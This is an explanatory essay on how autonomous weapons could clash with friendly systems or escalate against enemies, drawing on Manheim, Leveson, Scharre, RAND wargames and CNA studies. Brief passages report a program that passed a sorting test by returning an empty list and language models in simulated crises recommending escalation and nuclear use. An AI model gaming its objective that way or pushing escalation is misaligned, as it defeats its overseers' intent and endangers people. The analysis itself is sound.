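### A jammer and a drone that needs the signal

Sharing information solves the battery's problem because the force has a way to get nearly everything it wants, but sometimes no such way exists. Suppose an autonomous jammer travels with a supply convoy and blocks satellite navigation signals for several kilometres around, so that attacking drones lose their way. A friendly drone nearby needs the same signals to hunt for an enemy rocket launcher.

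Real jammers create this problem because they block a frequency for everyone in range who uses it. The Serval Cube, for example, blocks the control, navigation and video channels that drones use. *Ukrainian brigade trials Serval Cube EW dome in combat-like conditions* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the jammer suppressed every drone launched at it in a Ukrainian trial.

Even if the two design teams knew everything about each other's weapons, they would still face a trade-off. Their knowledge would prevent the worst outcome, in which the force launches the drone into the jamming and loses it for nothing. But the force would still have to choose between jamming to protect the convoy and not jamming so that the drone can hunt. Both options are on the Pareto frontier, since switching between them helps one task and harms the other.

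The choice depends on the relative value of the two tasks. Suppose jamming raises the convoy's chance of getting through from 70% to 95% but cuts the drone's chance of destroying the launcher from 80% to 10%. If C is the value of the convoy getting through and T is the value of destroying the launcher, jamming is better when 0.25C > 0.7T, which means C must be more than 2.8 times T. Neither weapon can measure that ratio with its sensors, because it depends on what the convoy is carrying, who is waiting for it and what the launcher might hit later. A person has to rank the goals, either on the day or beforehand in a form the software can use.

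Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian commanders had to make a similar choice, between jamming the Ukrainians and leading their own troops. According to New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic*, their ground-based jammers interfered with their own army's communications, and jamming equipment on some Russian jets interfered with the radars of others. The commanders often chose to lead their troops, which they could do because they noticed the interference and controlled the jammers.

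Engineers can sometimes prevent the conflict through design. A drone that navigates by camera does not need the satellite signal, so the jammer can stay on. Fibre-optic drones like those Vivdych describes would also avoid the conflict, but they need a pilot at the other end of the cable.

### What orders can clash over

Target lists clash when one weapon is assigned to destroy something that another weapon's mission depends on. For example, a drone may be following enemy fuel trucks to find their depot when another drone, whose list includes fuel trucks, destroys them. Comparing the lists beforehand would reveal the problem, but someone would still have to decide whether finding the depot was worth letting the trucks go.

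Rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire, can conflict even if the target lists match. Suppose one ally's ground robots offer enemy soldiers a road by which to surrender, while the other ally's drones treat any armed group on that road as attackers. The drones would then fire on soldiers who accept the offer with rifles on their backs.

Clashes over airspace are easier to foresee, because two objects cannot be in the same place at once. A drone circling at 500 metres may be in the path of friendly rockets, or of another drone diving at a target. Planners can often keep them apart by assigning them different heights or times.

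Radio spectrum and ammunition are harder to share because there may not be enough for everyone. Suppose two batteries draw on the same stock of 20 interceptor missiles, and each fires two at every incoming drone in case one misses. If both engage every drone, they use four missiles on each and run out after five drones. If they take turns, the stock lasts for ten. This part of the problem is miscoordination, and an agreement about who fires at what would solve it. But even then there would be no missiles left for an eleventh drone, so if the batteries protect different bases, someone should decide in advance which base matters more.

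Separate commands can cause a clash over any of these things and make it harder to resolve. Leveson cites the researcher Faverge's argument that communication gets harder and the risk grows as more levels of management separate two departments from their common manager. An air force's radar-hunting weapons and an army brigade's drones may share a commander only several levels up, and that commander is unlikely to read either weapon's target list.

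### Failures with and without an enemy

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five ways several AI systems can go wrong together. Its starting point is that designers usually give a system something measurable to pursue in place of what they want. The measure works as long as conditions stay roughly as the designers expected, but other systems can change those conditions.

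Manheim uses the term accidental steering for cases where several systems together push a situation into a state that at least one of them did not allow for. Suppose five drones are each ordered to destroy a different one of the five bridges in a valley to slow an enemy advance, but the army needs one bridge for its own retreat. Each drone's software measures success only by its own bridge. In one of Manheim's models, each system's measured success is its own contribution, x, but the real value to everyone is a + Σx if the total is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σx if it is above. Here each destroyed bridge counts as 1, and T is 4. The value is a + 4 after four bridges are destroyed and a − 5 after the fifth, although the fifth drone has recorded a success. No drone could have trapped the army alone, so testing one drone would not reveal the danger.

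Manheim's list includes coordination failure, in which systems clash even though their goals could be compatible. He models it as a contest in which each system's share of a resource is its bid divided by the total of all bids, and whatever a system uses for bidding is no longer available for using the resource. Two search drones on the same radio channel might behave like this if each raised its transmission power to overcome the other's signal. In the model, each gets half the channel whether both transmit at one watt or both at ten, but at ten watts they drain the batteries they need for searching.

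The other three failure modes require an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent learns where a system's model of the world is poor and exploits that weakness. An enemy who knew that the battery fired on anything unidentified could jam the replies of friendly drones so that the battery destroyed them. Input spoofing and filtering means supplying false evidence or hiding true evidence. An enemy could set out cheap transmitters that imitate radars, and switch off the real radars whenever a drone was collecting data. In goal co-option, the opponent takes over a computer that the system runs on or relies on, perhaps to alter a target list that a whole fleet uses.

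Manheim thinks designers can reduce these failures but not eliminate them, because every model has to be simpler than the world, and the world includes other systems with models of their own. His argument, like the claim that normal accidents are inevitable, includes no estimate of how often the failures will happen. He wrote in 2018 that the failures seen by then had caused little disruption.

He expects more sophisticated systems to trigger more of these failures. Hammond and colleagues think more capable systems could make the outcome of conflict worse, but they expect miscoordination to decline as AI gets better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They make an exception for situations where decisions must be split-second or communication is impractical. Combat is often like this. Better reasoning may well help two drones that can communicate, but under radio silence each has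 to guess what the other will do.

### Conflicting control actions

Leveson's account focuses more on who is in charge of what than on optimisation. She defines a controller as a person or program that issues commands based on a model of what it controls. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. If there is more than one controller, their models also have to match each other.

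She draws on Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely in overlap areas, where two controllers influence the same thing, and boundary areas, where they control separate things that share a border. Leplat cited a study of the steel industry in which 67% of the technical incidents that damaged equipment or materials happened where groups were working together, although such areas were only a small part of the whole. The study was about people in factories, so the figure is weak evidence of how often weapons would clash.

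In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an air traffic controller and the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance equipment gave contradictory instructions. One crew followed the controller and the other followed the equipment. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. Two armed drones in an overlap area could collide in the same way if one responded to its own collision sensor while the other took instructions from a battery directing traffic.

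An enemy drone could fly along the boundary between the sectors of two autonomous batteries. If each battery's software leaves targets on the boundary to the other battery, neither will fire. If both fire, each may detect the other's missile as an unidentified object entering its sector.

Engineers are still working out how to analyse such cases. In *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) write that the way engineers model teams of machines has gaps, and they propose a framework for finding hazards caused by how these teams work together.

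### Is this just bad command?

One objection is that none of this requires autonomous weapons. Human units also get incompatible orders and kill each other as a result. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that all the equipment worked exactly as intended, except perhaps the identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

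The orders, however, conflicted. The rules said that fighters had to sweep the area before any other allied aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the helicopters, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on a different frequency as a safety measure, and the two groups of pilots could not hear each other. The officer who tracked aircraft from a surveillance plane thought her responsibility ended at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was covering that area too. Six months earlier, the helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, but nothing had changed.

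One objection is that if experienced crews in clear weather could do this, armies need better staff work, whether or not their weapons are autonomous. The clash does come from staff work, because people write the orders for autonomous weapons too. But autonomy changes the chance that somebody will notice the clash before a weapon fires.

One reason is speed. Before firing, the lead F-15 pilot queried the helicopters' IFF several times, reported the contact twice by radio and flew past to look at them. Someone could have intervened at any of these steps, whereas an autonomous battery might detect a target and fire within seconds. Manheim writes that the speed of AI systems is "almost certainly beyond the point of feasible human control". But the extra time did not save the helicopters, and engineers can build delays into a machine if the army will accept them. The commander in Iraq had adopted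 rules of engagement meant to slow down any confrontation.

Another difference is that software follows its instructions literally. Manheim cites programs that met their objectives in useless ways, including one that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list. An autonomous battery ordered to let no unidentified aircraft past would fire on a damaged friendly plane with a broken transponder, whereas a human gunner might guess why the plane was not identifying itself.

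Literal obedience would have helped in Iraq, though. The rules required the lead pilot to report the unidentified aircraft to the command officer on the surveillance plane, but he did not, and he fired without waiting for that officer's approval. His commander later attributed some of the haste to other fighters, which would soon arrive and might get the credit. A machine instructed to report and wait would have done both, although a weapon that waits for approval is no longer fully autonomous. A machine might also have misidentified the helicopters, as the pilots did. The pilots had trained on photographs taken from the ground, none of which showed the extra fuel tanks the Black Hawks were carrying. An image classifier trained on the same photographs would have had the same gap in its training.

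The most important difference is probably that a fully autonomous weapon has no operator who can question an order. Leveson notes that people sometimes prevent accidents by departing from procedure, which makes them unreliable but safe. A pilot whose drone loses its signal near a friendly convoy can call the convoy and ask it to switch off the jammer. Software might be able to detect that its orders no longer make sense, but a drone without a link cannot contact anyone to check. Asking does not always help, as the crew of the Hessen found.

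The effect could be large even if autonomous weapons received no more incompatible orders than human crews do. Suppose that crews notice and resolve 95 of every 100 clashes, and the other five cause accidents. If safeguards in autonomous weapons caught only 50, the same orders would lead to 50 accidents, ten times as many. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because a clash that a crew resolves over the radio probably leaves little record.

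Units of the same force have a common superior, even if a distant one, who could compare their orders before launch, but opposing forces do not.

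## The view that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident

Some researchers think the worst accident would be one between opposing forces, because enemies have no common superior who could step in. In such an accident, machines on both sides would react to each other so quickly that a small incident would become a battle, or even a war, before any leader had decided to fight. People often call this a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices.

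The evidence for and against this view comes from trading programs, a Cold War warning system, and games played by people and by language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and none of it comes from fully autonomous weapons operating against each other.

### From a glint of sunlight to a battle

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a severe crisis in which two countries fear that war is about to break out and have swarms of armed drones operating close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. It can evade or fire back, and there is pressure to fire back because the enemy may destroy a drone that waits.

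Suppose the two swarms patrol the northern and southern sides of a disputed strait. Low sunlight glints off a northern drone, one of the false signals Altmann and Sauer mention, and a southern drone classifies the flash as a rocket launch and fires. Losing a drone is real evidence of an attack, so the northern swarm fires at the southern drone and at the ship that launched it. The ship's automatic defences fire back. By the time officers on both sides reach their governments a few minutes later, dozens of drones are gone and some sailors may be dead. The supposed rocket launch appears only in the southern recordings, so the northern ones show an unprovoked attack.

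The leaders then have to decide how to respond without knowing what started the fight. Neither government can rule out that the other started it deliberately, and waiting could be dangerous if a larger attack is coming.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation is an act that a state did not intend, for example because a machine malfunctioned. Inadvertent escalation is an act that a state intended without knowing that it crossed one of the other side's red lines. In this story, shooting at a glint of sunlight is accidental, while shooting at the ship would be inadvertent if northern commanders had approved that response in advance without realising that the south would treat an attack on a crewed ship as an act of war.

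In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) argues more broadly that any large collection of AI-equipped sensors and weapons, not just a swarm, could start a conflict by accident because their interactions would be too complex to model. Eckersley considers this the greatest risk of military AI and thinks it is worse between opposing nations than within one military.

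*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns of a slower route to a wider war, which starts with a deliberate decision. If machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a small fight loses fewer lives and less support at home. Rival powers may then start more small fights, and some of these could grow. Better software would not help, since more capable weapons would make such fights still more attractive. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, which gives each side a reason to attack first. Neither danger depends on a machine misreading anything, but both also make a flash war more likely, because they would bring more opposing weapons close together during a crisis.

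The machine-speed version needs autonomous weapons on both sides. Altmann and Sauer accept that it would not happen against an opponent that had none.

### Why enemies cannot test their weapons together

An army can test how two of its own drones will interact by flying them against each other on a test range. To run the same test, rivals would have to show each other how their weapons fight, which would invite what Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". For example, if a drone always turns away when a radar locks on to it, the enemy can use radars to steer it into an ambush.

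Each side could instead test its weapons against a guess at the other's software. But the guess would be based mostly on peacetime patrols, and the drones might run on different settings in a war. Governments also have reasons to mislead each other. For example, a country might exaggerate how readily and forcefully its weapons would retaliate, because that could deter an attack. Even a public statement of the rules would therefore reveal little about the real settings.

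### When an exchange dies out and when it grows

Each side's hidden settings matter because together they can determine whether an exchange of fire dies out or grows. Suppose northern weapons answer any attack with *a* times the force just received, and southern weapons with *b* times. If the north begins with force *x*, the south answers with *bx*, the north with *abx*, and so on. Each full round multiplies the force by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1, the exchange dies out, and the total force used by both sides is *x*(1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*). If *ab* is above 1, the exchange grows until one side runs out of weapons or somebody stops it.

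If each side's response is 0.8 times the size of the act it answers, a first act of size 10 leads to responses of 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. The total, including the first act, approaches 50, so even though the exchange dies out, it does five times as much damage as the first act alone. If each response is instead 1.2 times the size of the act it answers, the twentieth response is about 383 and the total by then is over 2,200. At two seconds per response, the exchange reaches that point in 40 seconds.

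Neither side can tell from its own software alone whether an exchange would grow, because that depends on the product of both sides' ratios. A northern ratio of 1.25 is safe only if the southern ratio is below 0.8. The north could protect itself by choosing 0.5, which is safe against any southern ratio below 2, but its commanders might worry that such a mild response would invite attacks.

Errors of perception make escalation more likely. Suppose both sides respond with 0.8 times the force they perceive, but their sensors overestimate every attack by 30%. Each response is then 1.04 times the last (0.8 × 1.3), so the exchange slowly escalates even though both sides' rules were meant to calm it down.

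Two sellers on Amazon got into a spiral of this kind in April 2011. According to Altmann and Sauer, their pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Ordinary pricing rules can do this. If one program always charged 1% less than its competitor and the other always charged 25% more, each round would raise the price by about 24%, and a $50 book would reach $23.7 million in about 60 rounds. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

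Unlike prices, weapons are limited by ammunition and range, and designers can program them to ignore small attacks or never to exceed a certain level of force. But a real response could also jump in severity in a way that the simple rule leaves out, as when the northern swarm goes from shooting at drones to shooting at a ship with people on it. If a person had to approve each response and took ten minutes each time, 20 responses would take over three hours, enough time for one government to call the other.

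### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to Scharre, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American stock market regulator, traced the crash to a program selling a large holding. A sale of that size would normally take several hours, but the program finished in 20 minutes because nobody had set it to take account of price or time. High-frequency trading programs, which can buy and sell faster than a person can react, then responded to the sale and drove prices down quickly.

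Others have disputed this explanation. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market. The head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. The trader's methods are also unclear. Scharre writes that the charges concerned high-frequency trading algorithms, while Eckersley describes a "point and click" trader whose actions affected much larger automated systems. Independent researchers think several causes probably combined to produce the crash.

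The dispute matters for the comparison with war because nobody intended any harm if the selling program started the crash, but if the trader did, a person profited from knowing how other people's programs would react. The military equivalent of the trader might be a militia or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight and provoked their weapons into doing so. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a similar case, in which an outsider hacks one country's weapon and uses it to attack another.

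Altmann and Sauer write that "circuit breakers", which suspend trading automatically, stopped the 2010 crash from spreading further. Regulators strengthened them afterwards. Scharre wrote in 2016 that rapid price drops set off a handful of breakers on an average day, and over 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The breakers seem to limit the damage from sudden drops without preventing them.

Markets resemble war in that traders hide their strategies, their programs act faster than people can supervise, and anyone who can predict a program can make money from it. But a flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash, because no authority can halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. Eckersley adds that financial and communications systems can usually recover from a cascade of failures, which may not be true of weapons.

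Other differences between markets and combat make accidental escalation less likely than a market crash. Everyone who trades a share sees the same price, so one large sale can affect all of them at once, while a drone affects only what it can reach. Weapons also act more slowly than trading programs, because missiles take time to fly and launchers have to reload. Trading programs interact constantly, so even rare kinds of failure soon show up, whereas opposing autonomous weapons have had few chances to meet. The crash is good evidence that competing programs can cause a rapid collapse that none of their owners wanted, but it gives little idea of how often weapons would do the same.

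### What Petrov did with a few minutes

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to headquarters. He thought it made no sense for the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he suspected the new computer system, so he reported a malfunction instead. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

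The delay between the warning and any possible impact gave Petrov time to draw on his knowledge of what a real first strike would look like, which was not part of the sensor data. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust warnings of very small attacks, but only after thinking of that possibility. Moscow could have asked Washington over their hotline, but this would not have helped much because, as Scharre points out, the United States would have denied launching missiles whether it had or not.

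Altmann and Sauer describe other Cold War false alarms, including one in which someone accidentally loaded training tapes into a warning system. Each time, people checked and found the mistake. They had time because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours, whereas with two drones on either side of a strait, there might be only a few seconds to check.

The incident is weaker evidence about what would have happened without Petrov. The system only gave warnings, so headquarters would still have had to decide whether to believe a report of an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, while Scharre thinks people can only guess. People can also look back at these false alarms only because none of them led to a nuclear war, so the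 known cases may make human judgement look more reliable than it is.

Delay also helps only if people use the time to question the machine's output. Horowitz warns that an officer with an AI warning system might trust it too much to reject a false alarm the way Petrov did. This tendency to trust machines too much is called automation bias.

### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used to examine escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems (lead author Yuna Wong, interviewed in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming*, 2020).

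Players could put their systems on different autonomous settings, and they used the settings to show resolve, in effect threatening an opponent by giving up some control. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. The fighting spread until people were dying, and Wong said it was "a different game after that." Wong's team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone much caring.

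Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. In the strait, for example, a southern captain might turn the ship away to show that the fighting was a mistake. A northern officer could understand this, but a drone might detect only that its target had changed course.

The weapons in this game were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what the organisers and players assumed about them. RAND calls the report exploratory. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which control the variables and run often enough to test a hypothesis statistically. The RAND game is useful for showing one way escalation could happen, but it cannot show how likely that is.

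*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a magazine feature, describes a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution that illustrated how an AI-enabled defensive system could send a crisis over Taiwan out of control. The organisers scripted the crisis, so the game could show how people would respond to such an accident but not whether one was likely.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial, according to its *Algorithmic Stability*. The trial varied how much AI the rival power had, which made no observable difference to the players' strategies. In general, players tried to combine several instruments of power whatever the rival's level of AI. The result is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because an opponent has AI, but only weak evidence against the flash-war argument, in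 which escalation starts when weapons fire without leaders' approval.

### Language models as leaders and advisers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues let language models make the decisions in simulated crises. The models tended to recommend escalation for unclear reasons, and some of their choices provoked arms races or called for the use of nuclear weapons. The study was influential, but it is now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced the ones it tested.

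A model's aggression is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose.

In a later game, the humans were more aggressive than the AI. The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University held a game about the Taiwan Strait in December 2024, with one American National Security Council run by people and another by AI. According to NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The AI also kept nearly the same priorities throughout, whereas the people shifted theirs from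 immediate provocations to long-term strategy. An adviser may be right to recommend restraint in a crisis, but a model that doesn't change its priorities as the crisis develops could miss something important.

The institute later had AI play the enemy in a game about defending the Arctic. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) states that the aim was to see whether an AI opponent could pursue coherent goals over several turns, stay within limits on escalation and behave in ways that experts found realistic. Because the organisers set those limits, the game did not test how aggressive a model would be without them.

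The results of these games seem to depend on the model, the scenario and the instructions, so they don't show that language models are generally more warlike than people.

They also provide little evidence about weapons, because a language model's willingness to threaten nuclear war does not indicate whether a drone will mistake sunlight for a rocket. A language model that advises a president produces text, which the president can read and reject. A drone's targeting software classifies shapes as targets or non-targets, and usually runs on a small chip that could not hold a leading language model.

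AI advice could still affect whether the conflict escalated after the shooting had started. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a scenario in which commanders receive an AI warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania. With only minutes to respond, they might have to rely entirely on the AI's judgement. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that such systems may favour escalation because they aim at tactical success and give too little weight to political consequences. Leaders who consulted one after the fight in the strait could technically refuse its advice, but they would have little else on which to base a decision.

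### Would leaders let it become a war?

Sceptics can point to history. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there were "no known instances of accidental war". Accidents had raised tensions between countries many times, but leaders had kept them from turning into wars.

Leaders can also choose not to retaliate. After the fight in the strait, both governments could ground their drones, blame a malfunction and start talking. This would be easier if only machines had been lost. Horowitz argues that leaders generally try not to limit their own options in a conflict, and that militaries want weapons that work, which rules out ones with serious safety flaws. On this view, governments would be reluctant to field a weapon that could start a war without their approval.

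That argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, Horowitz's main subject. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons, which are the ones that would start a flash war. The crew of the ship in the strait would probably trust its automatic defences long before any government trusted a computer with nuclear missiles.

Automation could also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software can process sensor data faster than people, which might reassure a government that no surprise attack was coming. But they also note that some kinds of automation are helpful when one side has them and harmful when both do. The south may be able to wait longer before deciding if only it can react at machine speed, but waiting becomes dangerous for both sides if the north can too.

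The historical record offers only limited reassurance, because it comes mostly from incidents in which people controlled the weapons and had some time to think. It includes few cases, if any, in which leaders learned of a battle only after machines had fought it. The term "accidental war" is also narrow. If an accident kills sailors and a president then orders an attack, historians may well say that the president chose the war. A flash war would probably involve such a decision too, so the record could still contain no accidental wars even after a flash war had happened.

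Leaders may also have less freedom than the sceptics assume. RAND's players found that the game changed once people had died, and a government whose sailors had been killed would be under pressure to respond. It might also have already limited its own options. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a nuclear-armed state afraid of losing a very fast conventional war could put its nuclear forces on higher alert or authorise field commanders to launch them.

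The flash-war argument is more convincing about how a fight could start than about how it would become a war. Opposing machines could plausibly start a fight that nobody wanted, since trading programs have done something similar and rivals can't test for it together. Whether that fight became a war would depend on leaders, who have a good record of stepping back, though under easier conditions. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that there was no evidence yet to settle the equivalent dispute about AI and nuclear stability, and suggested that both sides could be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it has improved. If armies follow the same pattern, the most dangerous period will be the first few years after rivals deploy these weapons near each other.

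## The view that the risk can be managed

People who think the risk can be managed accept that autonomous weapons will have accidents, but think that how often they happen depends mostly on things people control. Their reasons differ and sometimes conflict. Some say that armies control force in many ways long before anybody fires, while others say that soldiers make so many mistakes that machines might make fewer. Supporters also point to organisations that run very dangerous technology with few accidents, and to accidents that began with software decisions a government could have made differently. Nearly all the evidence comes from weapons, ships and aircraft that people were operating.

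### Control before the trigger

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) examines four common fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for what they do, and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. He concludes that the risk of civilian casualties and fratricide from these concerns is low. He suspects that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses on minor risks and overlooks larger ones, as he thinks the oil company BP did. In 2007 BP's new chief executive promised to put safety first and told employees to use lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

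Some of the fears depend on a machine having general intelligence, which Lewis considered a distant prospect in 2018. That judgement is now dated, although the targeting software in a drone usually still does one narrow job. He also objects that people who hold these fears treat a weapon as if it acted alone. In practice, lawyers review it, testers certify it for particular uses, planners decide where it goes, and rules of engagement limit what it may attack. "There is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon," he writes. If a weapon can recognise missiles but not insurgents, the military should certify it only for use against missiles.

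CNA (2018) had published much of the supporting data five months earlier, in *Redefining Human Control*. The data are about people's decisions. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week fired on girls cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four. During the high-intensity fighting in Iraq in 2003, fratricide caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

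CNA concludes that making decisions earlier, when people have time to think, helps more than having a person control the trigger, which is not enough on its own. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did this by studying normal daily life in an area before an operation, and by placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or to the force's own safety.

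CNA also reports that drones in Afghanistan had civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the way the military used the drones. In Uruzgan province in 2010, image analysts told a drone's crew there were children in a convoy, but the warning never reached the troops on the ground deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The incident supports Lewis's claim that the process matters more than the weapon, but it also shows that a military with all these layers of control can adopt a new weapon without the procedures to use it safely.

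According to CNA, fratricide was easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because friendly forces can tell each other where they are. Sharing positions could also reduce accidents between two autonomous weapons of the same army. However, most of the fratricide happened in the early, intense phases of the two wars, so some of the improvement may have come from the fighting becoming less intense.

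Lewis also applies the word "low" only to the four common fears, none of which is about weapons interfering with each other. He calls inadvertent engagements, including fratricide, a serious and immediate risk. He writes that units in war often misunderstand each other but usually keep talking until they have sorted it out, which a weapon operating without communications may be unable to do. Such a weapon may also have no operator to consult when its data conflict. On these points his view is fairly close to Scharre's.

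CNA's best example of an interaction accident involves self-driving cars. A study based on a little over a million miles of driving found that they were five times as likely as conventional cars to be in a crash, but were never at fault. In 2017 a self-driving bus correctly stopped behind a taxi, which then reversed into it. The software followed the rules but could not cope with drivers who broke them. The sample was small and the cars were early models, but they had the same problem as the battery and the silent drone. CNA recommends that weapons have an equivalent of defensive driving, with precautions beyond what the law requires.

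### The comparison with human error

If people err this often, an imperfect weapon could still be an improvement. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives six reasons why machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it has detected. It may have better sensors than people, such as radar that penetrates walls, and it can combine more information before it fires. It has no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to notice only what fits their expectations. A robot in a team with soldiers could also report any crimes it recorded, which might deter them.

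Arkin is thinking mainly of atrocities, but his first reason also applies to weapons that share an area. Two friendly drones that both hold fire when unsure will survive meeting each other. Whether designers would build weapons this way depends on what a delay would put at risk. An army can accept losing a cheap drone that waits too long, but if an air-defence battery waits too long, the people it protects may die, as happened at Tower 22.

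Arkin adds that machines will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation. In a later contribution to a debate, he proposed confining these weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states. CNA similarly suggests starting in settings with few civilians, such as air defence and underwater operations. These limits make sense for protecting civilians, but an autonomous weapon would also encounter the largest number of other weapons in a high-intensity war. CNA acknowledges that air defence still carries a risk of fratricide.

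The risk also depends on the type of weapon. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, thinks that most autonomous munitions would be about as controllable as current weapons, because a person still decides to launch each one. The Harpy, one such munition, may hit a radar on top of a school, but its algorithm isn't complicated enough to make it unpredictable. He worries more about reusable drones that search for insurgents, and most about software that plans whole battles.

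The main problem with Arkin's comparison is that an average error rate doesn't measure how errors spread. Identical machines are prone to common-mode failures, in which they all fail in the same way, while soldiers' mistakes vary and a crew can notice one and stop. Scharre points out that crews could halt the Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. Suppose crews start ten wrongful engagements for every one a machine starts, but crews stop after one shot and the machine fires all 12 of its missiles. The machine then errs a tenth as often but makes 12 wrongful attacks to the crews' ten.

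But people can also repeat an error several times before anyone notices it. At Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003, the pilots of American A-10 aircraft were told that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and they attacked a company of US Marines there at least eight times. About 20 minutes passed before anyone realised the mistake, and at least ten Marines died. If CNA's figures include these Marines, this incident accounts for more than half of the 19 fratricide casualties in that campaign.

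Scharre calls the choice between humans and machines a false one, because the two can work together. Over Serbia in April 1999, the weapons officer of an American fighter was guiding a missile towards a supposed radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. No person could make that correction with a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin's comparison with an unaided soldier is therefore too easy, and the harder test is whether the machine does better alone than with a person who can stop it.

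### What aircraft carriers do

High reliability theory, a long-standing rival to normal accident theory, began when researchers asked why some organisations that would be expected to have terrible accidents have hardly any. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe what they saw aboard American aircraft carriers. The crews were mostly young, almost all left within about 40 months, and they were landing jets on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs.

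Their clearest figure is the rate of serious errors in setting up the cables that stop landing aircraft, which they put at about one in a million. For each landing, sailors set four engines to match the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull out the aircraft's hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years.

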